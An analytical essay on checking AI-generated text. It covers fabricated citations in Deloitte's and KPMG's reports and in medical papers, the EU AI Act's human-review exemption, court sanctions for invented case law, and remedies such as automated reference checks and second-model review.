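In *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (2026), 117 teachers received 1,349 short AI-written comments on students' work and accepted 77.8% of them unchanged. Just under half of the teachers never edited a comment, while the most active tenth revised about two thirds of theirs. Some who made no edits may have seen only a few comments, since the number per teacher varied widely around an average of 11.5.

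If 7% of these comments had contained errors, as in the statistics study, about 94 would have needed correction. The teachers edited 299, but the count doesn't show whether those included the ones with errors. Much of the editing may have been for tone or length.

A ten-page study guide is harder to check than a 43-word comment, and its errors are less likely to become public than those in a podcast or a government report. The guide may reach only one class, and students still learning the subject are poorly equipped to notice its errors. So the absence of a scandal is weak evidence that a guide is sound. In the Turkish trial of an AI assistant for teachers, only a comparison across many classes revealed the harm to some students' achievement.

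### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In the best-documented case, a reader who knew the subject exposed errors in a consultant's report. Australia's employment department hired Deloitte in December 2024 to examine its system for checking whether people on welfare meet their obligations. The final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that do not exist. It also cited an article by Carolyn Adams that apparently does not exist, and gave a false title for a real article by Terry Carney.

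A welfare academic noticed the problems and told a journalist, who put them to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on 22 August, seven weeks after the date on the report. The department later released the enquiry along with other letters and emails. Bad formatting alone would not explain another of the enquiry's allegations, that Deloitte had used Carney's article, which argues against excessive conditions on welfare, to justify principles for the design of the system.

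Deloitte described how the errors arose in a letter to Australia's Department of Finance on 2 September. Its staff had used AI for two small jobs just before they delivered the work: shortening a prepared summary of a court case, and completing draft citations in the required style using a full list of sources that staff supplied. They used ChatGPT and an in-house system that ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, all well behind current models.

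According to the letter, the staff had been trained on the importance of checking AI output against the original material, and a review before publication corrected some errors but missed others. Deloitte had also used AI for a more ambitious task, helping to analyse the welfare system's computer code. That use went through an approval process, in which Deloitte gave the department a proposal setting out the risks. The errors came from a clerical task that probably seemed too minor to need approval.

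The employment department replied that Deloitte had blamed poor transcription and had never told it that AI was the cause. The department asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11. The Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025) gives the contract's value as A$440,000, so the refund was about 22% of the total.

Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a full review of the report, which led to corrected references, a revised account of the court case and a note on the approved use of AI. Joanne Gorton, the firm's chief executive in Australia, apologised in a letter of 14 October and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). The two letters are compatible if someone did review the output, but less thoroughly than the firm's rules require. The Department of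 Employment and Workplace Relations replaced the corrected report in February 2026 with a version containing further corrections, according to its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

Deloitte maintained throughout that the errors did not affect its findings or recommendations. That may well be true, because nothing in its account suggests that the faulty references shaped the analysis. The department was concerned that the errors undermined the report's credibility. Readers can't repeat months of work on a government computer system, but they can look up a footnote, and a false one gives them reason to doubt the parts they can't check.

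### KPMG and the difference between a real source and a relevant one

KPMG's *Total Experience*, an October 2025 report on how companies use AI agents to serve customers, had more serious problems. In *Chasing the Hallucinations* (June 2026), GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI text and false references, judged five of the report's 45 citations to be accurate. Another 28 resembled a real source but had a paraphrased title or some other false detail, and 12 were too vague to trace.

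GPTZero also assessed whether each source it could trace supported the claim attached to it. The table combines its two sets of verdicts.

| Citation | Supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Altered | 11 | 5 | 12 | 28 |
| Too vague to trace | – | – | – | 12 |

Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported its claim, while 11 of the 28 altered ones did. Five is a small sample, but checking that a source exists was clearly no substitute for reading it. For example, the report cited a Japanese railway company's 2019 press release for a claim that the company uses AI agents, but the press release doesn't mention AI.

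GPTZero has an interest in finding errors, since it ends the investigation by recommending its own tool. It acknowledges that the tool flags some real references because it can't find them online. GPTZero's strict definition also explains part of the headline result, because many of the 28 altered citations would still lead a patient reader to the right page.

The false claims are harder to dismiss. According to Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI*, the Financial Times verified the inaccuracies and contacted companies KPMG had described. The bank UBS called the account of its AI agents "factually incorrect", and Swiss Federal Railways said the description of its agents was "not accurate".

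GPTZero suspects that an AI research tool produced the case studies and that nobody at KPMG checked them. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that the extent of AI's involvement is unconfirmed. KPMG removed the report and said it was reviewing how it came to be published. City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* quotes KPMG as saying that it expects staff to follow guidelines that include "human oversight to validate content". Deloitte had a similar rule.

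By then the report had been public for more than seven months. Trade publications and a Czech newspaper had repeated its claims, and GPTZero found ChatGPT and Gemini citing it in their answers, so removing the report would not take its claims out of circulation.

EY, another of the four largest accounting firms, withdrew a study of loyalty programmes in May 2026 after GPTZero found apparent AI errors in it. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) lists five cases, including one in South Africa, in which AI-generated text or references slipped into official or quasi-official documents.

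Many of the people who exposed these errors already knew the facts. The academic knew the literature on welfare law, UBS knew its own software, the Post's journalists knew what their articles said, and Adair knew the student whose profile had been copied. A false claim about something no reader knows first-hand could go uncorrected for much longer.

### References in medical papers

A research letter in *The Lancet* gives a count of sound papers as well as faulty ones, which the individual cases lack. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues audited the references in 2,471,758 papers that appeared in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research, between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), an automated system searched four databases for the 97.1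 million references that had an identifier from PubMed, the main index of medical research. It recorded an ordinary mistake if the cited work existed but the identifier was wrong, and a fabricated reference if it found no such work in any of the databases.

The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 880 contained at least one over the whole period, but the rate rose steeply.

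| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The number of fabricated references rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 per 10,000 in early 2026. The 2026 figure is higher than the share of affected papers (36 per 10,000) because some papers contained more than one. In one urology paper, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated, though 91% of affected papers had only one or two.

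Even in early 2026, the audit detected no fabricated references in more than 99.6% of papers. The true rate of fabrication is probably higher than the audit found. The audit excluded the 28.5 million references without a PubMed identifier, and fabrications may be more common among these because an invented work has no genuine identifier. The researchers also estimated how many of the flagged references were really fabricated, but not how many fabrications the system missed.

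AI is a likely cause of the rise, but the audit could not establish this. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that the sharp increase began in mid-2024. Papers usually take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so the timing roughly fits the spread of chatbots after late 2022. The researchers also considered paper mills (businesses that sell fake research) and changes in how databases index papers as possible causes. Two authors shared 15 fabricated references across 11 papers in the same surgical journal, which looks more like organised fraud than carelessness.

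The delay also means papers from early 2026 mostly reflect the AI tools of 2025. Newer models invent far fewer references, so the rate could fall even if more researchers use AI. It could also keep rising for a while if enough authors who once typed their own references now leave them to a chatbot.

These papers had been checked more than almost any podcast or study guide, since the archive is largely peer-reviewed. Computer science has had the same problem. Fortune reports that GPTZero found invented references in papers that had passed peer review and appeared in the final proceedings of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Reviewers' main job is to judge methods and conclusions, and few would have time to look up every reference.

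The consequences may be greatest in review articles, which had a 57% higher rate of fabricated references than other papers. Doctors' guidelines often rely on such reviews. Some of the fabricated references have already spread to other articles and systematic reviews, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*. A claim with a fabricated reference may still be true, but the reference gives guideline writers no evidence to examine. At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

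CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* reports that Topaz had been studying AI for 15 years when an AI app inserted a fake citation into one of Topaz's own papers while helping to polish it. The citation got through several layers of peer review before an editor noticed it.

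## Who answers for work that nobody examined

Deloitte and KPMG both expected their staff to check AI output, yet both issued reports with faulty references. That expectation is hard to enforce unless someone defines what counts as a check, as European Union law now does for some published texts.

Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. It covers text that AI has written or altered and that someone publishes to inform the public on a matter of public interest. Whoever used the AI must disclose its role, unless they used it for personal and non-professional purposes. They are also exempt if the text went through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

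### What counts as review in EU law

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain these terms. They are meant to guide the authorities that enforce the Act, but they are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Human review means that someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examines a text's substance and, at a minimum, checks its facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor actually uses the power to approve, change or reject the substance, for reasons such as factual accuracy or the reliability of the sources. Spell-checks, automated review, cursory approval and simply having an editorial policy don't qualify. In one of the Commission's examples, AI-written articles still need a label after a second AI system edits them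 and a person corrects the grammar.

The biology teacher's skim would fail this test. A school secretary's line-by-line reading might fail it too, for lack of knowledge of the subject.

The exception no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change after the reviewer has signed off. Someone who approves a report and then asks a chatbot to shorten it by a third would have to label the result or, presumably, review it again. Late changes like this are a realistic risk, since Deloitte traced its errors to small tasks that staff did with AI just before delivery.

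The guidelines don't specify how much fact-checking is enough. A teacher who carefully checks a fifth of a guide's claims has examined some of its substance, but leaves most of its errors in place. The test also depends on what the reviewer did rather than how many errors remain, so a text can pass with several mistakes. That is probably unavoidable in a legal rule, because an authority can ask for records of a review but can't count errors that nobody has found. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, describes a voluntary code that encourages publishers to document their procedures and train their staff, which would give the authority records to inspect.

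A work can go without a label only if someone has reviewed it and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. Readers should be able to find that person's or organisation's name and contact details easily.

### Four products under the test

The table applies the Commission's guidelines to four kinds of product. The guidelines do not cover school study guides, so those entries are inferences from the general definitions.

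| Product | Does the text rule apply? | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| Self-published guide | Yes, if the public can get it and it covers a subject such as climate change or vaccination. Probably not for a guide to cellular respiration or a handout for one class | A label, or competent review and editorial responsibility |
| Company report | Yes, if it is public and covers something like investor information or sustainability. No, if it stays inside the company | A label, or review by staff in a relevant role and editorial responsibility |
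| Consultant's private advice | No, because nobody publishes it | Nothing under this rule |
| Podcast | Not to the audio, though it could apply to a published transcript | A label on the audio if it counts as a deepfake, even after a full review |

The author remains responsible for the self-published guide. An online shop that only sells it has no duty under the Act to label it, although the Commission encourages such businesses to preserve existing labels. The maximum fine is the higher of €15 million and 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or the lower of the two for small businesses. An author who counts as a small business and has an annual turnover of €40,000 could therefore pay at most €1,200.

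For the company report, the legal duty falls on the company, not on the employee who typed the prompt. Responsibility is less clear when one company writes a report and another publishes it. In the Commission's example of an advertising agency, a client that has no say in whether or how the agency uses AI is not responsible for labelling. The agency would have to take reasonable steps, such as adding a contract term, to make sure its label reaches the audience.

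The rule does not cover private advice, even though a client may rely on it far more than a casual reader relies on a web page. Advice to a client can also become a public document, as Deloitte's report did when the Australian government published it.

Podcasts come under a separate part of Article 50(4), on deepfakes. A deepfake is AI-generated or altered audio, video or imagery that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission's examples include a podcast that clones the voices of a newspaper's regular presenters. The Commission also says a realistic imitation of someone who could plausibly exist may be a deepfake, so a podcast with two invented but lifelike hosts may need a label.

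The deepfake rule has no exception for human review, so an editor who checks every sentence of a script must still label the cloned voices. But a publisher who has an obviously synthetic voice read an unchecked script may not have to label the audio under either rule. The deepfake rule mainly protects listeners from being misled about who is speaking, and does little to ensure that anyone has checked the script.

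Even for text, Article 50(4) doesn't require anyone to review it. A publisher can add the label and release the text unread, which takes almost no effort. Readers can't tell from the label whether anyone has checked the text, since a cautious publisher may label reviewed work too.

### What a lawyer's signature promises

American courts already had a rule to apply when lawyers began filing briefs that cited invented cases. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing certifies that its contents are well founded, based on a reasonable inquiry. Goble's *AI Made It Up. The Lawyer Signed His Name* traces the rule to 1938 and quotes a Delaware judge who called the duty to check "personal and nondelegable".

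Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, tracks decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It had 1,455 cases in mid-May 2026 and more than 2,000 by late October, according to *3 Strategies To Reduce AI Sycophancy In Legal Work* (Ott, 2026). *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (Legal Reader) reports 574 American cases for the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025.

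Vaquill, which publishes guides to checking AI-generated legal citations, found 885 American entries in the database for people representing themselves and 587 for lawyers, so the totals are not counts of punished lawyers. The database includes only the invented cases that someone noticed, so some of its growth may come from judges and opponents checking more carefully.

Courts and the Commission have similar ideas of what counts as a check. In a trademark case in New York, a defence lawyer cited 60 cases in one brief, 14 of which did not exist. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that the lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never personally checked the citations. Looking up all 60 cases would have taken three hours at three minutes each. After two more filings with false citations, the judge entered a default judgment, so the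 client lost the case. In October the judge also ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

The European Court of Human Rights applied a similar standard in November when it barred a Romanian lawyer for two years from representing people before it. Her submissions cited cases that did not exist and real ones that contradicted her argument. According to The Irish Times' *Lawyer barred from European court over ‘numerous’ errors in submissions* (2026), the court considered that even a quick look at its database would have exposed many of the errors.

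### Who in the chain answers

Several people may handle a document before it reaches a court, and judges have differed over whom to hold responsible. The Delaware judge whom Goble quotes fined a senior lawyer $2,500 for a brief with invented quotations but did not penalise the firm. The firm had an AI policy, had trained more than 200 people and required an experienced lawyer to check AI output. The fined lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, so a lack of knowledge or authority could hardly explain the failure.

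In another Delaware case, a judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third was local counsel, who had received the brief at the last minute but accepted responsibility (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). This suggests that judges sometimes consider how much chance a person had to review the work, even when the duty formally applies to everyone who signs.

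Someone who lends their name to a document is answerable for it even if they had no part in it. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You’re Out* (2026) describes a lawyer who let other people use his login to file papers that he had not written, reviewed or authorised. One of the papers still contained a chatbot's remark introducing "a revised and more coherent version of the text". The court treated the remark as evidence that the lawyer had abandoned his duties.

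Responsibility can also fall on the person in charge. In Mississippi, a law clerk used AI on a court order that cited a nonexistent decision and attributed statements to fictitious people. The judge called the errors clerical. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that an appeals court took the case away from the judge in October because an observer might doubt the judge's impartiality.

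Penalties vary just as widely. A Brooklyn judge found that a lawyer had broken Rule 11 by citing an invented case but imposed no sanction. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse* (2026) explains that penalties under the rule are optional and must not exceed what is needed to deter a repeat. Ohio's highest court suspended a lawyer indefinitely for both using invented cases and quotations and neglecting clients.

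Modest fines may not make checking worthwhile as AI improves. Suppose a brief cites 30 cases, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being invented, and courts notice half of the briefs that contain an invented case. About 1.5% of briefs would get the lawyer into trouble. Vaquill puts the median penalty at $3,000, so not checking would cost an average of about $44 a brief. If looking up the cases takes an hour worth $300, a lawyer who thought only about the fine would skip it. Checking would be worthwhile only if the total cost of being caught, including fees, discipline and lost clients, exceeded about $20,000.

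### Preprints, journals and contracts

Researchers have no oath or signature like a lawyer's, but some places where they publish now treat authorship in a similar way. arXiv is a website where researchers post papers, mostly in physics, mathematics and computer science, before peer review. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check AI output. Under the announcement, each author takes full responsibility for a paper's contents "irrespective of how the contents were generated" (quoted in FlowingData, 2026).

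Such evidence includes invented references and leftover chatbot remarks, like an instruction to fill in the real numbers from an experiment. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that some authors will then have to submit papers that have already passed peer review, typically three of them, before the restriction ends. Co-authors usually share responsibility if they agreed to be listed. For teams of thousands, arXiv would instead ask the collaboration to identify and discipline whoever posted the paper without permission.

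Dietterich argues that if the authors did not check the AI's output, readers can't trust anything in the paper. That doesn't hold in every case. A false reference is good evidence that nobody looked it up, but weaker evidence about an experiment, which the authors may have run with great care. But readers can't see which parts the authors checked, so they have a reason to doubt all of it.

In Times Higher Education's *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*, the economist Jim Miller considers a year's ban for chatbot-generated references excessive. Miller compares such references to a speeding offence and argues that they don't show that a scholar is deceptive. A year's ban could do lasting harm to someone looking for a first job. But looking up one's own references is among the easiest checks an author can make, and a warning would do little to deter people who post many papers.

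A more basic problem is that the ban can only catch careless work that leaves clear traces. Aaron Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, checked 100 references from specialised academic search tools. These tools retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation, so they almost never invent one. Their remaining errors are subtler, such as citing a real paper that doesn't support the claim. An author who uses such a tool and reads none of the papers could be as negligent as one who relies on an ordinary chatbot, yet leave no evidence that meets arXiv's standard.

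arXiv has also limited how much people can submit. It received 40,363 papers in September 2026, nearly twice as many as two years earlier, and since October each person has been able to submit only two a month. According to The Insider, a Russian news outlet, rejected papers count towards the limit because they also take up moderators' time. A paper with several authors counts only for the person who uploads it, so a productive team can still post many papers by taking turns.

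When journals act, they usually do so after publication, by retracting the paper. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* describes a government-funded study of China's space industry that had errors in 17 of its roughly 40 references. The paper was retracted, and its author was banned from publishing in journals for three years. But publishers had acted on very few of the faulty papers in the *Lancet* audit.

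A client who receives faulty work may get money back under its contract, as the Australian government did from Deloitte. Other people harmed by the work, such as a scholar whose name appears on an invented book or a reader who has already acted on a false claim, are not parties to the contract, and the refund does not help them.

AI developers have used their terms to pass the duty to check output to their customers. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024 told users to evaluate output for accuracy before using or sharing it, with human review where appropriate. The user is often the better person to check, since only the user knows what the product is for. But a developer can prevent the same error for millions of people at once, and it decides whether a tool tells users when it can't read a file. Article 50 of the AI Act requires developers to make generated content detectable by machine,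 but it doesn't require them to make that content accurate.

### Blame without control

All these rules depend on identifying a person who should have checked the work. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that this person may have had little power to prevent the failure. A "moral crumple zone" is a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

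In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are generally unable to do what the policies ask of them. The promise of oversight can then make a flawed algorithm seem safe to adopt and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews the plan.

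The obvious reply is that nobody has to publish work they have not read. A power plant operator may have seconds to react to a fault that engineers built in years earlier, but the author of a self-published guide can take another week, publish half of it or publish nothing. Someone who can't detect the errors in a text still controls whether to put it in front of readers. The reply works well for the author and for the senior lawyer in Delaware, who both chose to release the work and could have waited.

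Holding people responsible for what they choose to publish works less well when they represent themselves in court. They choose to file a document, but may not know that a chatbot can invent a case, and often can't afford a lawyer who would. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, whom Willison quotes, calls it a scandal that AI tools have betrayed so many of them. Blaming someone for a decision to publish is therefore fair only if they also knew about the risk and had a reasonable alternative. Still, an opponent has to spend time and money on an invented case whoever filed it, so a court can't simply ignore the mistake.

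### Fifty reports a day

Suppose a company tells a junior employee to approve 50 AI-generated reports a day for publication. Each is 3,000 words, which takes 12.5 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Checking 20 important facts at half a minute each takes another 10 minutes. Reviewing all 50 reports would take almost 19 hours, but the employee can review only 21 in an eight-hour day without breaks.

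Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the problem as a simple condition. If *V* is the number of items, *L* the time each one needs and *C* the reviewer's available time, proper review is possible only when

*V* · *L* ≤ *C*.

Here *V* · *L* is 1,125 minutes and *C* is 480, so the employee has time for 43% of the work. Either the rest goes out unread or every report gets a lighter check. Naito cites evidence that reviewers with less time become more lenient. When promotions left patent examiners with fewer hours for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

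Hard work would do little to protect the employee from blame. Suppose one report in 20 contains a serious error, and the employee catches 70% of the errors in the 21 reports they review each day. Of the 2.5 faulty reports that arrive on an average day, about 1.8 still go out. If outsiders expose one in 20 of those, they will expose about 19 faulty reports that the employee approved in a year of 220 working days. They would expose about 28 if the employee approved everything unread, so diligence prevents fewer than a third of these cases. Each of the remaining 19 would look like carelessness to anyone who didn't know about the quota.

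This is very close to what Elish describes. The employee has the power to reject a report but not the time to find out which ones to reject. Making the employee feel more accountable might help a little, as it seemed to in Le and Kunz's experiments on AI complacency, but it can't provide the 11 extra hours a day the employee would need. Green's criticism also applies, because the company can truthfully tell clients that a person approves every report, which makes the reports seem safer than they are.

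The reply about choice is still correct, but it applies to the manager rather than the employee. The manager set the quota of 50 reports a day and could have set it at 20, hired more reviewers or released the reports with a notice that nobody had checked them. Naito's analysis mainly concerns courts, patent offices and journals, which can't control how much other people send them. A company that generates its own reports can control how many it produces, so it has a weaker excuse for overloading its reviewer.

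Hiring would solve the problem only while output stayed roughly constant. Three employees could handle the 50 reports with some time to spare, but if the number of reports grew by 30% a year, they would fall behind again in less than 12 months.

The employee keeps some responsibility. Someone who has time to read 21 of the 50 reports and reads none has failed to do the part of the job they could do. Someone who records a full review that never took place has also failed, because the false record hides the problem from the manager and from readers. An employee who says that only 21 got a proper review has done most of what can fairly be expected, though a junior person may worry about losing their job for saying so.

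Under Article 50(4), the company could not rely on the employee's approvals, because a quick click is not a review. Reports on matters of public interest would therefore need labels, and the company would pay any fine. A court applying Rule 11 to 50 legal briefs would start instead with whoever signed them. If the junior employee signed them, the judge could impose a lighter penalty or none, as with the local counsel in Delaware. But the firm might defend itself by citing a written policy that required an experienced lawyer to check all AI output. Before accepting that defence, the judge would need to find out how many briefs the firm had given each lawyer to check.

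## Ways to make a small amount of review count

The employee who must approve 50 reports a day has time to review 21. A manager who can't add hours can still change how the employee uses the available time. A teacher with only twenty minutes for review has the same problem on a smaller scale. Researchers and consultants have proposed many remedies but have tested only some of them.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Main cost |
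|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for assumptions and open questions first | The system guesses what the user wanted | Mostly recommendation | A few minutes, or a long delay if the user is away |
| Checkpoints before decisions that are hard to undo | An early mistake spoils the later work | Tested with people and simulated agents | Interruptions |
| Checking claims by risk | Time goes to harmless claims | Used in a study, but not compared with other methods | Judging the risks |
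| Random sampling | Reviewers look only where they expect trouble | Statistical theory | Many checks |
| Links from claims to source passages | Nobody opens the source | Tested with people in a laboratory | The tool has to offer them |
| Automated reference checks | Fabricated references | Tested on real papers | Seconds, plus false alarms |
| Review by a second AI model | Errors the person has no time or knowledge to find | Tested on planted errors | Cents to dollars, plus reading time |
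| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Deference to the AI | Tested with people, with mixed results for generative AI | Effort that people dislike |
| Planted errors with feedback | Fading attention | Mostly recommendation | Staff time, and the risk of publishing one |
| Rotation and session limits | Fatigue and familiarity | Recommendation | New reviewers may know less |

### Before and during the work

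A misunderstanding is easiest to correct before the system has written anything. The user can ask the system what it would assume, which sources it would use and what information it needs, and reply before it starts the draft. For the biology guide, these questions might have revealed that the system had neither the textbook nor the content of the test, though not that it would misplace glycolysis.

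Yang and Ma (2026), in *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*, propose that users also tell the system which subjects they know well, so that it can add warnings when answering questions on other subjects. Given a computing specialist's profile, the models added warnings on 1 of 30 computing questions and on all 30 medical and legal ones. Given a literature professor's profile, they added warnings on all 30 computing questions. The models followed the profiles, but the pilot had no human users, so it doesn't show whether such warnings help anyone catch an error.

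The user can set checkpoints at decisions that would be hard to reverse, such as settling a report's outline or sending the report to a client. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, well-timed checkpoints saved users time on tasks that contained a mistake. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all the changes together, which would interrupt the user less often than asking for review at each step.

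### Choosing which claims to check

To check by risk, the reviewer lists the claims most likely to be wrong or to do the most harm, and starts at the top. This applies the checking rule to each claim, with rough guesses in place of probabilities. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) used a version of this method because experts could not check every sentence of an AI-written research report. It selected about 40 important and risky claims from each report but did not compare this with a random selection, so it doesn't show how many more errors the method finds.

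A reviewer who checks only the parts that seem risky never learns about errors in the rest. A few random checks can reveal these errors and, over time, show how often the system is wrong. If a share *q* of claims is wrong, the chance that *n* random checks find nothing is (1 − *q*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*q*. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, recommends this many clean checks before declaring that a kind of task needs no review. In the paper's own test, 140 clean briefs were enough to put the error rate below 2.1%, with 95% confidence.

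A teacher who could tolerate one wrong statement in 100 would therefore need about 300 clean checks. At half a minute each, the checks would take two and a half hours, which the teacher could spread over 15 guides by doing 20 checks per guide. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the system stays the same. If errors cluster in a few guides, or the developer replaces the model halfway through, 300 clean checks are weaker evidence than the calculation implies.

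### Following a claim to its source

A citation helps only if someone opens the source and finds the relevant passage. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) tested a design that makes this easier by letting readers unfold a citation to see an excerpt from the source, then unfold the excerpt's own citations to see the evidence behind it. In a laboratory study, people who used the design revised AI-generated claims substantially better than people who could chat with an AI about the papers, with about the same effort. The quality of their revisions shows that they used what they read, but it does not measure how many errors they caught.

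Software can take over the simpler job of checking that a cited work exists. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that extracts each reference from a document, searches the web and scholarly databases for it, and compares the title, authors and other details. On references from real papers, the tool caught 444 of the 467 that were fabricated or had false details (95%) and wrongly flagged 149 of the 2,889 genuine ones (5%). GPTZero's tool caught 338 (72%) and wrongly flagged 1,358 (47%). Shi and colleagues designed both the test and the higher-scoring tool, so an independent comparison might find a smaller gap.

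At that rate, CiteAudit would wrongly flag two or three references in a report with 45 genuine ones. It checks ten references in about 11 seconds, so the whole list would take under a minute. The reviewer would then look up two or three entries instead of 45. Someone should look up each flagged reference before acting on it, because mistakes can do serious harm when a check has consequences. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) reports that the organisers of ICLR, a machine learning conference, rejected 647 submissions for fabricated references without sending them to review.

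For the effort it takes, this check may be the best remedy for fabricated references. It would not have caught KPMG's railway press release, which exists but doesn't mention AI agents. A person or a model still has to read the source.

### What a second AI model catches

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI reviewers. The best, GPT-5.5, found 71 errors for about 30 cents a paper. The worst, a commercial reviewing tool, found 30. Together, the eleven found 93, so a second reviewer can catch much of what the first one misses. Running the same model three times found no additional errors.

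All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one, Litvak had removed a paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. A second model may therefore be least useful for catching omissions, such as fermentation missing from a study guide, which are also the hardest errors for a reader to notice.

Reading the results takes time too. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about seven for each planted error it found. Some of the other comments may have pointed out faults in the original papers, but Litvak did not measure how many were false alarms. At half a minute per comment, a person would need about 25 minutes per paper.

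Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, did measure false alarms. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and tested twelve reviewers. Most had false-positive rates below 10% on the unaltered papers. The choice of model mattered most. With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the planted errors in the astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Both studies used models from the first half of 2026, so current models may well find more errors.

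Misused citations were the hardest errors to find in astrophysics. A reviewer called Skepthical, which has to retrieve and read the cited papers, caught 46.7% of them, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. Skepthical had no such advantage in machine learning, where the models seemed to know the literature already. It may therefore help to give the second model the textbook or the original papers along with the draft, especially on a subject that few people write about.

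The user should also avoid telling the reviewer that someone has already checked the draft. *Counting the Bandages* cites research in which misleading descriptions of code made an AI reviewer miss faults. Removing the descriptions restored its performance, but warning it about them did not.

### Why two models can make the same mistake

If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors independently, only 4% will get past both. AI models don't make errors independently, because they learn from similar text and developers train them in similar ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlapped more when the models were accurate, came from the same developer or shared an architecture.

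Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how correlated AI judges' errors were when picking the better of two answers. If *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ* between their errors, they provide about as much evidence as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.206 therefore provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones.

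Three leading models from different companies were each right about 92% of the time. A majority vote of the three was right 93.3% of the time, compared with about 98% if their errors had been independent (0.92³ + 3 × 0.92² × 0.08). All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as chance would predict, so using another company's model does not guarantee an independent check. Leading models shared far fewer errors with small open models, but the small models were much less accurate.

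*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of AI judge were wrong in the same places, though the cause is less certain. Possible reasons include shared training, overly literal reading and unwritten scoring conventions, but the data could not separate them. Disagreements among the human raters may also have contributed.

The two peer-review studies used planted errors, so their results may overstate how well a second model would find errors in practice. A model reviewing a guide written by a similar model has to find the mistakes such models tend to make, and it may share the misconceptions that caused them.

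### Agreement with expert reviewers

Several studies have compared AI judges with experts, and the results depend heavily on what the experts saw first. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), people saw an AI's scores for research reports along with its justifications, and called 97.5% of the scores reasonable. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared ten pairs of AI-written reports. The AI judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, compared with 58% agreement between two experts.

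*BenGER* (2026) compared an AI judge with human reviewers who assessed German legal exam answers without knowing who had written them. Their agreement on whether an answer should pass was 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a stricter test of whether the AI could replace an expert, it passed on answers written by people but failed on answers written by AI. The failure is more relevant to reviewing AI-generated work.

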